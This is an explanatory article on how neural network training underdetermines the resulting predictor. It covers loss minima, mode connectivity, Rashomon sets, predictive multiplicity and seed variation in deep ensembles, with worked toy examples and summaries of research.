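# Deep ensembles, double descent and multiple loss minima as evidence that training underdetermines a predictor

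## What does it mean for training to underdetermine a predictor?

Machine learning produces predictors, which are functions that take an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, and return an output, such as a label or a number. Training underdetermines a predictor when several different functions satisfy the training data and the training objective equally well, so that something else, often a random number, determines which one training produces. Researchers cite three findings about neural networks as signs that this happens. First, the error that training minimises has many low points. Second, averaging the predictions of several networks that started from different random weights (a deep ensemble) usually beats a single network. Third, as networks grow, their error on new examples can fall, climb to a peak around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then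 fall again (double descent). All three findings show that training leaves something open, but what it leaves open differs from one finding to the next, and the difference matters when the predictor is used.

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Training starts from some initial weights, usually random ones, and changes them step by step to lower the loss on the training examples. The basic method, gradient descent, moves all the weights a little in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The predictor is the function from inputs to outputs that the network computes, and two different settings of the weights can give exactly the same predictor.

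The random seed is the number that starts the deterministic formula a computer uses to generate "random" numbers. Barring hardware quirks, runs with the same seed start from the same weights and go through the data in the same order. The training pipeline is everything else that shapes a run: the data, the network's architecture, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and its settings, and the rule for choosing which finished network to keep.

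Practitioners test a predictor on examples they set aside at random before training. The resulting held-out accuracy is evidence of how well the predictor will perform on further examples from the same source, but of very little else. If the inputs in use differ from the training inputs, for example because a hospital buys a new camera, the predictor faces a distribution shift, and its held-out accuracy is no longer enough to establish how well it will perform.

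### The definition, and five claims that hide behind it

The definition in general use comes from forty researchers, most of them at Google. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write P for the distribution of the training data and define the risk of a predictor f as its average loss on fresh examples (X, Y) from P:

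R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ is the loss on one example. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk. The near-optimal set is the set of those predictors. The definition puts no number on "many" or "similar", so anyone who applies it has to choose a tolerance.

In their 2020 paper, D'Amour and colleagues list deep ensembles, double descent, loss-landscape analysis (the study of the loss as a function of the weights) and Bayesian deep learning (which works with a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting) as fields in which underspecification was already a core idea. They thought its consequences beyond held-out data had been neglected, so they retrained practical systems from different seeds to look for them.

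So the older fields and the newer worry share a word. It helps to split what the word covers into five claims, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Many weight settings fit the training data about equally well.
2. Some of those settings compute different functions.
3. The functions give different outputs on held-out inputs.
4. The functions give different outputs under distribution shift.
5. The difference matters for some use of the predictor.

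Evidence for one claim on the list does not automatically support the next, and the claims do not form a strict chain of implications. Two functions can agree on every held-out input and still differ under distribution shift. Disagreement on ordinary inputs can also matter without any shift, as when two equally accurate models disagree about a loan.

People use "underspecification" for several of the claims on this list, sometimes within one paper. In their introduction, D'Amour and colleagues describe many distinct ways to reach the same held-out performance and give different weight configurations as an example. Many weight settings would fit that description even if they all computed the same function. Their formal definition counts predictors, so it requires different functions. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a post for general readers, D'Amour and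 Heller (2021) describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the ones the pipeline enforces, which is close to the claim about use. The formal definition is the safest to adopt because it doesn't presuppose the stronger claims.

### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a machine has two sensors that measure the same quantity t, and they always agree during training, so x1 = x2 = t. The target is y = 2t, and a linear predictor outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2.

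On every training example the output is (w1 + w2)·t, so the average squared error is

L = (w1 + w2 − 2)² · m,

where m is the average of t². Any pair of weights that sums to 2 is perfect. These pairs form a whole line, with (2, 0), (0, 2) and (100, −98) all on it.

The initial weights determine which point on the line gradient descent reaches. The slope of L with respect to either weight is 2m(w1 + w2 − 2), so each step adds the same amount to both weights. Their sum moves towards 2 and their difference never changes. If the run starts with w1 − w2 = c, it ends at w1 = 1 + c/2 and w2 = 1 − c/2.

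| Initial weights | Final weights | Held-out error | Output on the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The first two predictors give 1.5 and 0.5 on the input (1, 0), which is a distribution shift because the sensors never disagreed in training. On held-out inputs the sensors agree and all three predictors give the same correct answers, so no held-out test of any size would tell them apart. Many weight settings therefore fit the training data but compute functions that differ under shift. Whether this difference matters depends on how the predictor is used. It is harmless if the sensors never disagree in use. But if the second sensor can fail and an operator shuts the machine down whenever the output exceeds 1, the initial weights determine whether the machine stops.

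In the last row of the table, the pipeline always starts from zero, so it always returns (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and outputs 1 on the shifted input. The training data leave the answer as open as before, and the pipeline returns this solution only because of a convention about where to start. That convention doesn't make the answer especially likely to be right. If the true quantity is 1 and the second sensor has died, the right output is 2, and all three predictors miss it. The formal definition doesn't count this pipeline as underspecified, because it could return only one predictor. Whether the data settle the function is therefore a separate question from whether the pipeline returns the same function each time, and we can answer only the second by checking whether retrained networks agree.

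Training can also leave the weights poorly determined when two features are nearly equal, which is more realistic than exact equality. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) gives the case of two features with a correlation of about 0.99, where quite different mixtures of the two achieve nearly the same error. If both features have variance 1 and y = x1 + x2, using the weights (1.5, 0.5) instead of the true (1, 1) adds 0.25 × 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.005 to the mean squared error, about 0.13% of the variance of y. Few held-out tests would detect such a small increase, but the two predictors differ by 0.5 on the input (1, 0).

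Parikh sorts the causes of multiplicity by whether more data would help. Statistical causes, such as noise and small samples, fade as the data grow. Structural causes persist however much data of the same type arrives. Procedural causes come from choices in the modelling process, such as the starting point of the optimisation. The case of correlation 0.99 is mostly statistical, since enough examples will eventually reveal the small gaps between the features. The case of exact equality behaves like a structural one, because more examples with x1 = x2 change nothing, though a single labelled example with x1 ≠ x2 determines both weights. It fits the scheme a little awkwardly, since Parikh traces structural multiplicity to loss functions with several separate minima and to unobserved variables, and the sensor example has neither. In either case, the choice among the solutions is procedural.

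D'Amour and colleagues give a less artificial example, a textbook model of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only that combination of β and D, just as the sensors determine only w1 + w2. For example, infections grow at 0.1 per day both when β = 0.2 per day and D = 10 days, and when β = 0.6 and D = 2. But according to the model's equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%. In the paper's own simulations, fits that match the early data identically predict peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the value of D from which gradient descent starts determines which forecast results. The shift here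 is the passage of time between the early data and the peak. The data were generated from the model itself, so the disagreement is not due to a wrong model.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians had encountered the problem long before deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, called it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. His easiest case is choosing the best five of 30 candidate variables for a regression. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and many of them typically come within 1% of the lowest error while implying that different variables are important. He also briefly mentions training a small neural network 100 times from new random weights on simple three-dimensional data and finding 32 distinct minima with about equal test error. This is nearly a small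 version of the 2020 seed experiment, though D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, says he noticed this only after finishing the larger study. Breiman's result is limited as evidence because, although he writes that each minimum gave "a different picture", he doesn't report how often the 32 networks disagreed on held-out inputs or how they behaved under distribution shift.

Later authors formalized the effect as the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a chosen class whose loss is within a tolerance ε of a benchmark. They differ over the benchmark and the data that define the loss. Parikh uses the loss on the dataset at hand and compares with the best model in the class. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), use the expected loss over the whole population and compare with a reference model fixed beforehand, such as a flowchart already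 in use in an emergency room. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) observes that researchers tailor the definition to the study, some to training fit and some to performance on unseen data. For linear models, the set is an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution, as Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026). With the two equal sensors, the ellipsoid becomes an infinite strip containing all weights with |w1 + w2 − 2| ≤ √(ε/m).

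The strip also shows how a Rashomon set differs from a pipeline's near-optimal set. A Rashomon set is defined for a class of models, so it contains both (1, 1) and (100, −98), whether or not any sensible training run would end at those points. The near-optimal set contains only predictors the pipeline could return. The Rashomon set can therefore be huge even when the pipeline always returns the same predictor.

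The term "underspecification" has no settled meaning yet. D'Amour describes the 2020 experiments as a study of Rashomon effects under that name. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, treat underspecification as an extension of Breiman's idea. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) uses the word for one cause of multiplicity, too little information in the data, and lists randomness in training as another.

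Predictive multiplicity is narrower. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, apply the term when a model with nearly the same error as the baseline gives a different label to at least one training example. Two of their measures are discrepancy, the largest share of predicted labels that could change if a single competitor replaced the baseline, and ambiguity, the share of examples whose predicted label at least one competitor would change. Their toy case has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square, with one label on each diagonal. No straight line separates the labels, and four linear classifiers tie for best with 25 errors each. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and the predicted label of every point depends on which classifier is chosen. The sensor example, by contrast, has a large Rashomon set but no predictive multiplicity.

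Marx and colleagues also prove that discrepancy is at most 2R + ε, where R is the baseline's error rate. Wherever two classifiers give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. In the toy case the limit is 2 × 25% = 50%, and the classifiers reach it. The same argument applies to held-out error rates. Two classifiers that each err on 1% of held-out inputs can disagree on at most 2% of them. High held-out accuracy therefore tightly limits disagreement on held-out inputs, but not on shifted inputs, where the error rates can be anything.

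Models with similar accuracy have a lot of room to disagree when that accuracy is modest. On the COMPAS data, records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of individuals. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of individuals. These differences arise without any distribution shift, and they matter to the defendants.

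Cortesi and colleagues give a recent example with neural networks. They used twelve combinations of architecture and optimiser to forecast the daily volatility of large American stocks, a noisy task. When they compared networks with the same architecture, initial weights and data order but different optimisers, the held-out predictions differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. This disagreement had a practical effect, since portfolios built on the forecasts earned comparable risk-adjusted returns before costs but required amounts of trading that varied by up to 58%. Because the optimiser is part of the pipeline, this is mainly a comparison between pipelines and is weaker evidence about the effect of the seed.

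In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) treat a Rashomon set as important only where the choice of a model from it would influence outcomes in the world. Their general definition of multiplicity requires the models to be close on every performance measure the developer has chosen, but to differ by more than a set threshold on some further measure. The definition covers predictive multiplicity when the further measure is the share of conflicting labels, and the failure that worried D'Amour and colleagues when it is accuracy under a particular shift.

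The number of near-optimal models for a task is a poor guide to how much their predictions differ. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets, changing one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the data, or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). Changing the initial weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks than changing either of the other two, because accuracy was more spread out, but those networks tended to disagree more about individual inputs.

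## How many minima does a network's loss have, and how many are the same function?

The perfect solutions of the two-sensor problem form a line because there are two weights and the training data impose only one equation on them, w1 + w2 = 2. Similarly, a neural network with p weights must satisfy n equations to reproduce n numbers exactly. If p is larger than n, the solutions usually form a surface with p − n dimensions.

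Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that the weights with zero squared loss typically form a surface of p − n dimensions, where p is the number of weights and n is the number of training examples. The squared loss is L(w) = Σ f_i(w)², where f_i(w) is the network's output on training example i minus the right answer, so the loss is zero only where every f_i is zero. Each of the n equations f_i(w) = 0 typically removes one dimension from the space of weights. The proof requires that the training inputs be distinct and that the network's outputs vary smoothly with the weights. The count holds only "generically", meaning that it can fail for some sets of labels, but an arbitrarily small change to the labels restores it. The surface may also be empty, since some networks cannot fit their data. Cooper rules that out for networks whose last hidden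 layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, given a suitable smooth activation function (the nonlinear step that each unit applies).

To fit its training data exactly, a network with b outputs must satisfy b equations for each example. For a classifier with a million weights and the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, that makes 500,000 equations and leaves about 500,000 dimensions of exact fits. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem doesn't cover most image classifiers. Their usual activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs max(0, z) and has a corner at zero. Their usual loss, the cross-entropy, approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it.

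So the number of minima is typically infinite, and the useful question is how many different functions they compute.

### Copies of one function

We can write a network with one hidden layer as f(x) = W₂η(W₁x), where η is the activation function. Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit, and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Swapping two rows of W₁ and the matching columns of W₂ reorders the units without changing any output. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, about 10^1166, and two such layers have about 10^2333. If the units all differ, each ordering is a separate point in weight space, and all of them compute the same predictor.

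ReLU units add continuous families of copies. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Each hidden unit therefore contributes one dimension of copies. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, removes this freedom because one value of c gives the smallest penalty, but it doesn't remove the copies made by reordering units. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that rescaling also changes how sharply the loss curves around a minimum. The simplest measures of a minimum's "flatness" therefore depend partly on which copy is measured, not just on the predictor.

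Whether the copies are isolated points depends on whether the network has more units than it needs. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) studies a network with one layer of ReLU units trained to match a target built from k such units. If the network has exactly k units, it has k! isolated global minima, one for each ordering of the units, but if it has more, it has a continuous manifold of global minima. This is because two units with the same incoming weights can split a fixed total outgoing weight in any proportion without changing the function. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) also describes this freedom.

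The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how a spare unit joins the copies. Suppose unit 1 has incoming weight 1, unit 2 has incoming weight −1, and both have outgoing weight 1. Unit 3 is idle, with outgoing weight 0. Units 1 and 2 can trade places as follows:

1. Set unit 3's incoming weight to 1, then gradually transfer unit 1's outgoing weight to unit 3.
2. Unit 1 is now idle. Move its incoming weight to −1 and transfer unit 2's outgoing weight to it.
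3. Unit 2 is now idle. Move its incoming weight to 1 and transfer unit 3's outgoing weight to it.

The network computes |x| at every point along this path. In *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, Baturin (2026) uses the same technique in a proof about low-loss paths.

A count of dimensions suggests that the exact fits are not all copies of one function. A network with 784 inputs, 512 ReLU units and 10 outputs has 407,050 weights, including the constant terms. Fitting 10,000 training examples exactly, with ten outputs each, imposes 100,000 equations and leaves roughly 307,000 dimensions of exact fits. Rescaling units accounts for only 512 of these dimensions, and reordering units accounts for none. Unless many units are idle or duplicated, varying the weights along nearly all of these dimensions therefore changes the function.

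However, those functions may differ only on inputs that don't occur in the data. If the inputs are images of handwritten digits and a corner pixel is blank in every image, the 512 weights leading out of that pixel can be set to any value, which changes the function but not its output on any digit with a blank corner. The count of dimensions is therefore evidence that equally good weight settings compute different functions, but not that those functions disagree on held-out inputs.

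### Curved paths between trained networks

In 2018 two groups independently found that minima from separate training runs are not isolated. Until then, researchers usually pictured each minimum at the bottom of its own valley, and measurements along straight lines between trained networks seemed to confirm this. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and measured the test error along the straight line between them (*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, 2018). The error rose to 90% for VGG-16, an older image classifier, which is as bad as guessing among the ten classes. For two newer residual networks, the worst errors were 80% and 66%.

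Garipov and colleagues then kept the two trained networks as fixed endpoints and joined them by two straight segments that meet at a third weight setting, θ. At each step they picked a random point on this path, computed the loss there and moved θ to lower it. For a residual network on CIFAR-100, training loss and test error were nearly constant along the finished path. Such paths are not unique. For one pair of VGG-16 networks 50 units apart, two searches from different seeds placed the bend at points 29.6 units apart.

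Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, adapted a method that chemists use to find the easiest route between two states of a molecule. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two minima and adjusted each one to lower its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain so that it didn't slide back towards either minimum. They kept the networks evenly spaced and added more wherever there was a bump in the loss. The training and test losses stayed essentially level along the finished paths, while the test error rose slightly. They conjectured that the minima are points on "a single connected manifold of low loss".

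That conjecture goes well beyond the experiments, which covered ten minima for each architecture, all found by ordinary training. Other weight settings also fit the training data, including some that do badly on test data, but the experiments weren't designed to find them.

Theoretical results on whether minima are connected are mixed. Huang and Deng report a theorem by Nguyen for sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. It states that all weight settings with loss below any given level form one connected set, so all global minima are connected. But the width the theorem requires depends on the number of training examples. Cooper (2020), in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, says that layers with more units than there are training examples are wider than those used in practice, and calls the set of exact fits "possibly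 disconnected" in the general case. Baturin proves that for networks with one hidden layer of m units and d inputs, the climb in loss between near-optimal solutions shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(d+1)). This is a weak guarantee, since with ten inputs, halving the bound takes 2,048 times as many units. The climbs in his experiments were tiny, at most about 0.00002 at widths of 16 and above.

The optimiser can also determine which piece a run reaches. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compared AdamW, the standard optimiser for large networks, with the newer Muon. With weight decay, AdamW implicitly limits the size of the largest weight, while Muon limits how far a weight matrix can stretch a vector. For wide enough ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the exact fits within each optimiser's limit form a connected set. However, Zhang and colleagues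 constructed a problem on which the two optimisers take a small network to separate pieces of the zero-loss set, so every path between them passes through higher loss. For the language model GPT-2, they found low-loss paths both between runs with the same optimiser and between runs with different ones.

### Loss barriers on a straight line

A bent path leaves a lot of room for detours, so later work concentrated on the straight line. The loss barrier between two weight settings w_A and w_B is the largest amount by which the loss on the line between them exceeds a straight-line blend of the losses at its ends:

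B = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L(λw_A + (1 − λ)w_B) − [λL(w_A) + (1 − λ)L(w_B)] }.

Two networks are linearly mode connected when they have similar losses and the barrier height B is about zero. To calculate B, some researchers subtract the plain average of the two networks' losses, and some use the error rate instead of the loss, so barrier heights from different papers aren't always comparable.

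Two networks can compute the same function even when a high barrier separates them. The earlier network for |x|, without its spare unit, is an example. One setting has incoming weights (1, −1) and its reordered copy has (−1, 1), with both outgoing weights equal to 1. At the midpoint between them, both incoming weights are 0, so the output is 0 everywhere. If the training inputs are 1 and −1, the average squared loss is 0 at both settings and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier between them is 1.

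Frankle and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to study when in training a run's destination is settled. They partly trained a network, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. If the barrier between the finished copies was about zero, they called the network stable at the step where it was copied. Standard image classifiers became stable early in training. After that point, the remaining random choices still change the weights, but they no longer create a substantial barrier between the copies. Runs that start from different initial weights share no training, and the straight lines between their final weights usually cross regions of high loss.

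In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for a wide enough network, most of the solutions that training finds can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them. Part of their evidence was that the barriers between independently trained networks looked statistically like the barriers between one network and random reorderings of itself. The conjecture predicts this similarity, but finding it doesn't establish that a suitable reordering exists.

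According to Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, the formal version of the conjecture requires a single reordering of network A that removes the barrier to every other network in the set at once. Most experiments test a weaker claim, because they find a new reordering for each pair of networks. If the formal version holds, any two of the other networks, B and C, are joined by two straight segments that meet at the reordered A, without any reordering of B or C. This is the one-bend path of Garipov and colleagues, with a trained network at the bend.

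Ainsworth and colleagues (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, searched for the reorderings. They had three methods:

- **Activation matching** pairs units that respond alike to the same data.
- **Weight matching** pairs units with similar weights and needs no data.
- **The straight-through estimator** learns a reordering by lowering the loss of the averaged network. *Model Merging* (2026), a thesis, rates it the best of the three, at the cost of an extra round of training.

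Ainsworth and colleagues used these methods to remove the barrier between large networks trained independently on challenging datasets. They say Entezari and colleagues had demonstrated this only for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

Whether reordering removes the barrier depends on the network's width. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues removed it only after making the layers of ResNet-20, a small residual network, 32 times wider and those of VGG-16 four times wider. The barrier that remained in narrower networks is hard to interpret, because no search can try all 512! orderings of a 512-unit layer, and a good one may exist that nobody has found. A barrier can also remain after a good match because averaging the networks reduces how much their units vary from input to input. Jordan and colleagues (2022) found in *REPAIR* that this variation shrinks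 in deeper layers until some units are nearly constant, and that restoring it lowers the barrier without changing the matching.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have symmetries besides the reordering of units. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) covers four nested classes of transformation: reordering units, splitting and sharing them in proportions, rotating a layer's vector of activations, and applying any invertible matrix. The last applies inside an attention head, the component that relates one position in a text to another. The head's scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse leaves the scores unchanged. Using these transformations, Theus and colleagues found straight lines with low or zero barriers between independently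 trained Vision Transformers (image classifiers) and between GPT-2 models.

The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, each with two places where a 64 × 64 invertible matrix can be inserted, so each of its predictors has a family of copies with about 1.2 million dimensions, ignoring weight decay. The model trained on far more text than it has weights, so Cooper's count doesn't guarantee it a continuum of exact fits. But any minima it has still form a continuum because of these copies.

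Theus and colleagues suggest that distant minima may correspond to "functionally similar solutions", but their experiment can't establish this on its own. Aligning two networks through an exact symmetry removes the loss barrier between them without changing either network's function, so two networks that labelled an image differently before alignment still do so afterwards.

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, weaken the inference further, because they nearly removed the barrier without aligning the networks. They averaged the weights of independently trained networks whose layers were 16 or 32 times the usual width. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the averaged network was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. Aligning the networks first by weight matching increased the drop to 5.1 points. For VGG-11, the drop was 1.3 points without alignment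 and 7.0 with it. The averaged network's loss also came close to the originals' once they rescaled its outputs by a constant, which changes its confidence but not its labels. The experiments cover only small datasets, and the effect disappeared with weaker weight decay.

Ito and colleagues explain the result by showing that the averaged network behaves like an average of the two predictors. Suppose two networks for |x| have four units each, and the first uses units 1 and 2 while the second uses units 3 and 4. Averaging the weights halves every incoming and outgoing weight, so each network's contribution shrinks to a quarter, and the merged network computes ¼|x| + ¼|x| = ½|x|. It keeps the shape of |x| because the two networks barely interfere with each other. If they computed different functions, the merged network would compute a shrunken average of the two. The loss can therefore stay flat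 along the straight line between two very wide networks even if they are quite different predictors.

### Do the predictions change along a low-loss path?

To tell whether two minima compute the same function, we have to compare their outputs. The geometry of the loss isn't enough, because the function may or may not change along a path of constant loss. As the units for |x| swap positions, the loss stays at zero and the function stays the same. In the sensor problem, the loss is also zero along the line w1 + w2 = 2, but every point on the line computes a different function.

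Garipov and colleagues tested indirectly whether the networks along a path compute the same function. They averaged the predictions of the network at one end of the path with those of a network a fraction t of the way along it. If the two networks made the same predictions, averaging would change nothing. For the residual network on CIFAR-100, the error of the averaged predictions began to fall at about t = 0.1. From t = 0.4 onwards, it was as low as the error from averaging the two independently trained networks at the ends. So the predictions on held-out images had already changed substantially before the midpoint. They also built trivial paths, on which averaging doesn't produce this gain.

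The networks at the ends differ too. Draxler and colleagues found at most a 70% overlap between the test images that two of their minima misclassified. Later work, notably by Fort and colleagues, compares the predictions directly.

Predictions also change along straight lines between aligned networks. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 copies of ResNet-20 at 16 times its usual width, aligned them in pairs and moved a tenth of the way from one network to its partner. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, a net gain of about 18 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and then fell towards the middle of the line. The class scores near the start of the line are close to a constant multiple of the original ones, so most labels evidently stay the same. But some must change, because identical predictions would give identical accuracy. Moving towards a random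 point instead of a trained network produced no gain.

There is less evidence on how these functions behave under distribution shift. Zhang and colleagues report that networks on the line between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution can do better on data from a different distribution, so behaviour under shift also changes along the line. But they compared two pipelines rather than two seeds. Other researchers have looked for minima that rely on different shortcuts in the data.

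Huang and Deng attribute the connected valleys to the reordering and rescaling symmetries. These symmetries can't fully explain the paths that Garipov and colleagues found, because moving along a symmetry keeps the network's predictions fixed, while the predictions change along those paths. Yunis (2026) argues in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that none of the common theoretical explanations accounts for mode connectivity.

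The line between a copy and a different function is less sharp than the algebra suggests. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied layers in which some weights are fixed, so that the units are no longer interchangeable and reordering them should no longer produce copies. Depending on the data, it still can. Suppose the fixed weights cut one unit off from a particular pixel. If the neighbouring pixels always reveal that pixel's value, the unit can infer it from them and replace a unit that receives the pixel directly, although it may need larger weights. The reordered network then gives the same outputs on every input that resembles the training data. If one pixel fails in use and its neighbours do not, the outputs can differ, as they did when the two sensors disagreed.

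## How different are the predictors that different seeds produce?

To compare predictors directly, we need several of them from one pipeline, and a deep ensemble provides them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the recipe in 2017:

1. Draw separate random initial weights for each of M networks.
2. Train each network on the same data with the same settings.
3. For a new input x, average the probabilities that the M networks give to each label y: p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σ p_m(y | x).

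The deep ensemble method developed from bagging, an older method that trains each network on a different random resample of the data. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, report that different initial weights are enough in practice, and that resampling the data can make the ensemble worse.

The networks in a deep ensemble are trained with the same pipeline and differ only in their seeds, so each is an independent sample of the predictors that the pipeline can produce. The differences between them therefore provide an estimate of how much the predictor depends on the seed. But a small ensemble will probably miss rare outcomes. If 1% of runs produce an unusual predictor, an ensemble of five has only about a 5% chance of including one.

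### Separate seeds compared with variations on one network

Fort and colleagues asked whether networks trained from different seeds differ more from each other than variants of a single trained network do. They trained a small convolutional network (64% test accuracy), a medium one (71%) and a ResNet-20 (90%) on CIFAR-10. They repeated some experiments on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

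They first compared the weights by cosine similarity, θ₁·θ₂ / (‖θ₁‖‖θ₂‖), which is 1 when two weight vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The weights of networks from different seeds were almost perpendicular. This is weak evidence that the networks compute different functions, because reordering a network's units leaves its function unchanged but usually gives weights nearly perpendicular to the originals.

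The predictions are more informative. Fort and colleagues measured the disagreement rate, the share of inputs to which two networks give different labels. Inaccurate networks have more room to disagree, so they divided this rate by the error rate of the network they were comparing with a reference network. The result is a diversity score:

diversity = (disagreement rate) / (1 − accuracy).

Two identical predictors score 0. Now suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on ten classes and their mistakes are independent. Exactly one of them is right on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of inputs. Both are wrong on 1%, and they choose different wrong labels in eight out of nine of those cases. They therefore disagree on 18.9% of inputs, and dividing by the 10% error rate gives a score of 1.89.

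Fort and colleagues varied a trained network in four ways: by moving its weights in random directions, by switching off random units, and by drawing new weights from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights from late in training. At similar accuracy, networks trained from separate seeds had clearly higher diversity scores than any of these variations. The gap was wider on harder tasks and with more powerful networks. The scores for separate seeds were still below the limit for networks with unrelated errors, so these networks share many of their errors.

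They also followed a low-loss path between two independently trained networks, like those Garipov and colleagues had found. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path while the predicted labels changed. This directly confirms what Garipov and colleagues had inferred from averaged predictions.

Networks trained from different seeds also differ on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. They measured how far each network's probabilities were from the group's average, using a divergence that is 0 when all the networks agree. The divergence was 0.384 for separate seeds, 0.153 for snapshots from a single training run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for three of the methods of varying one network. This shows that the functions differ away from the training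 data, but not that one of them is better, because none of the ten labels is right for a house number.

### Which images are wrong, and how many

A high disagreement rate could mean that some seeds produce better networks than others, or that all seeds produce equally good networks that make different mistakes. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, distinguished between these explanations by training a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for four different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data). He repeated the training 60,000 times at each length, changing only the seed.

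| Training length | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 epochs (untrained) | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 epochs | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

The 64-epoch networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best exceeded 95%, making over 10% fewer mistakes than average. To test whether such advantages carry over to other images, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether seeds that did well on the first half also did well on the second. They did after short training, but after 64 epochs the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by just 0.02 percentage points. Retraining many times and keeping the best scorer would therefore gain almost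 nothing on new images from the same source.

Jordan explains the remaining variation with a simple model. Let ε_i be the share of runs that misclassify test image i. Suppose that a network's mistake on one image makes its mistakes on others neither more nor less likely. The test error is then an average of n separate coin flips, each with its own bias, and its variance across runs is

Var = (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

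For the 64-epoch networks, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 that Jordan observed. For the 4-epoch networks, it gives 0.22 points, far below the observed 0.56, because some briefly trained networks really are better than others.

One pair of images illustrates the independence. About 36.2% of the networks classified the first image correctly, and 60.7% the second. If these results were independent, 21.97% of networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Jordan adds that only five of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images depart from independence by more than two percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly all the networks get most images right, and a pair of such easy images can't depart from independence by that much. The close match between the two standard deviations is better evidence, because even a slight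 tendency for mistakes to occur together would add up over millions of pairs.

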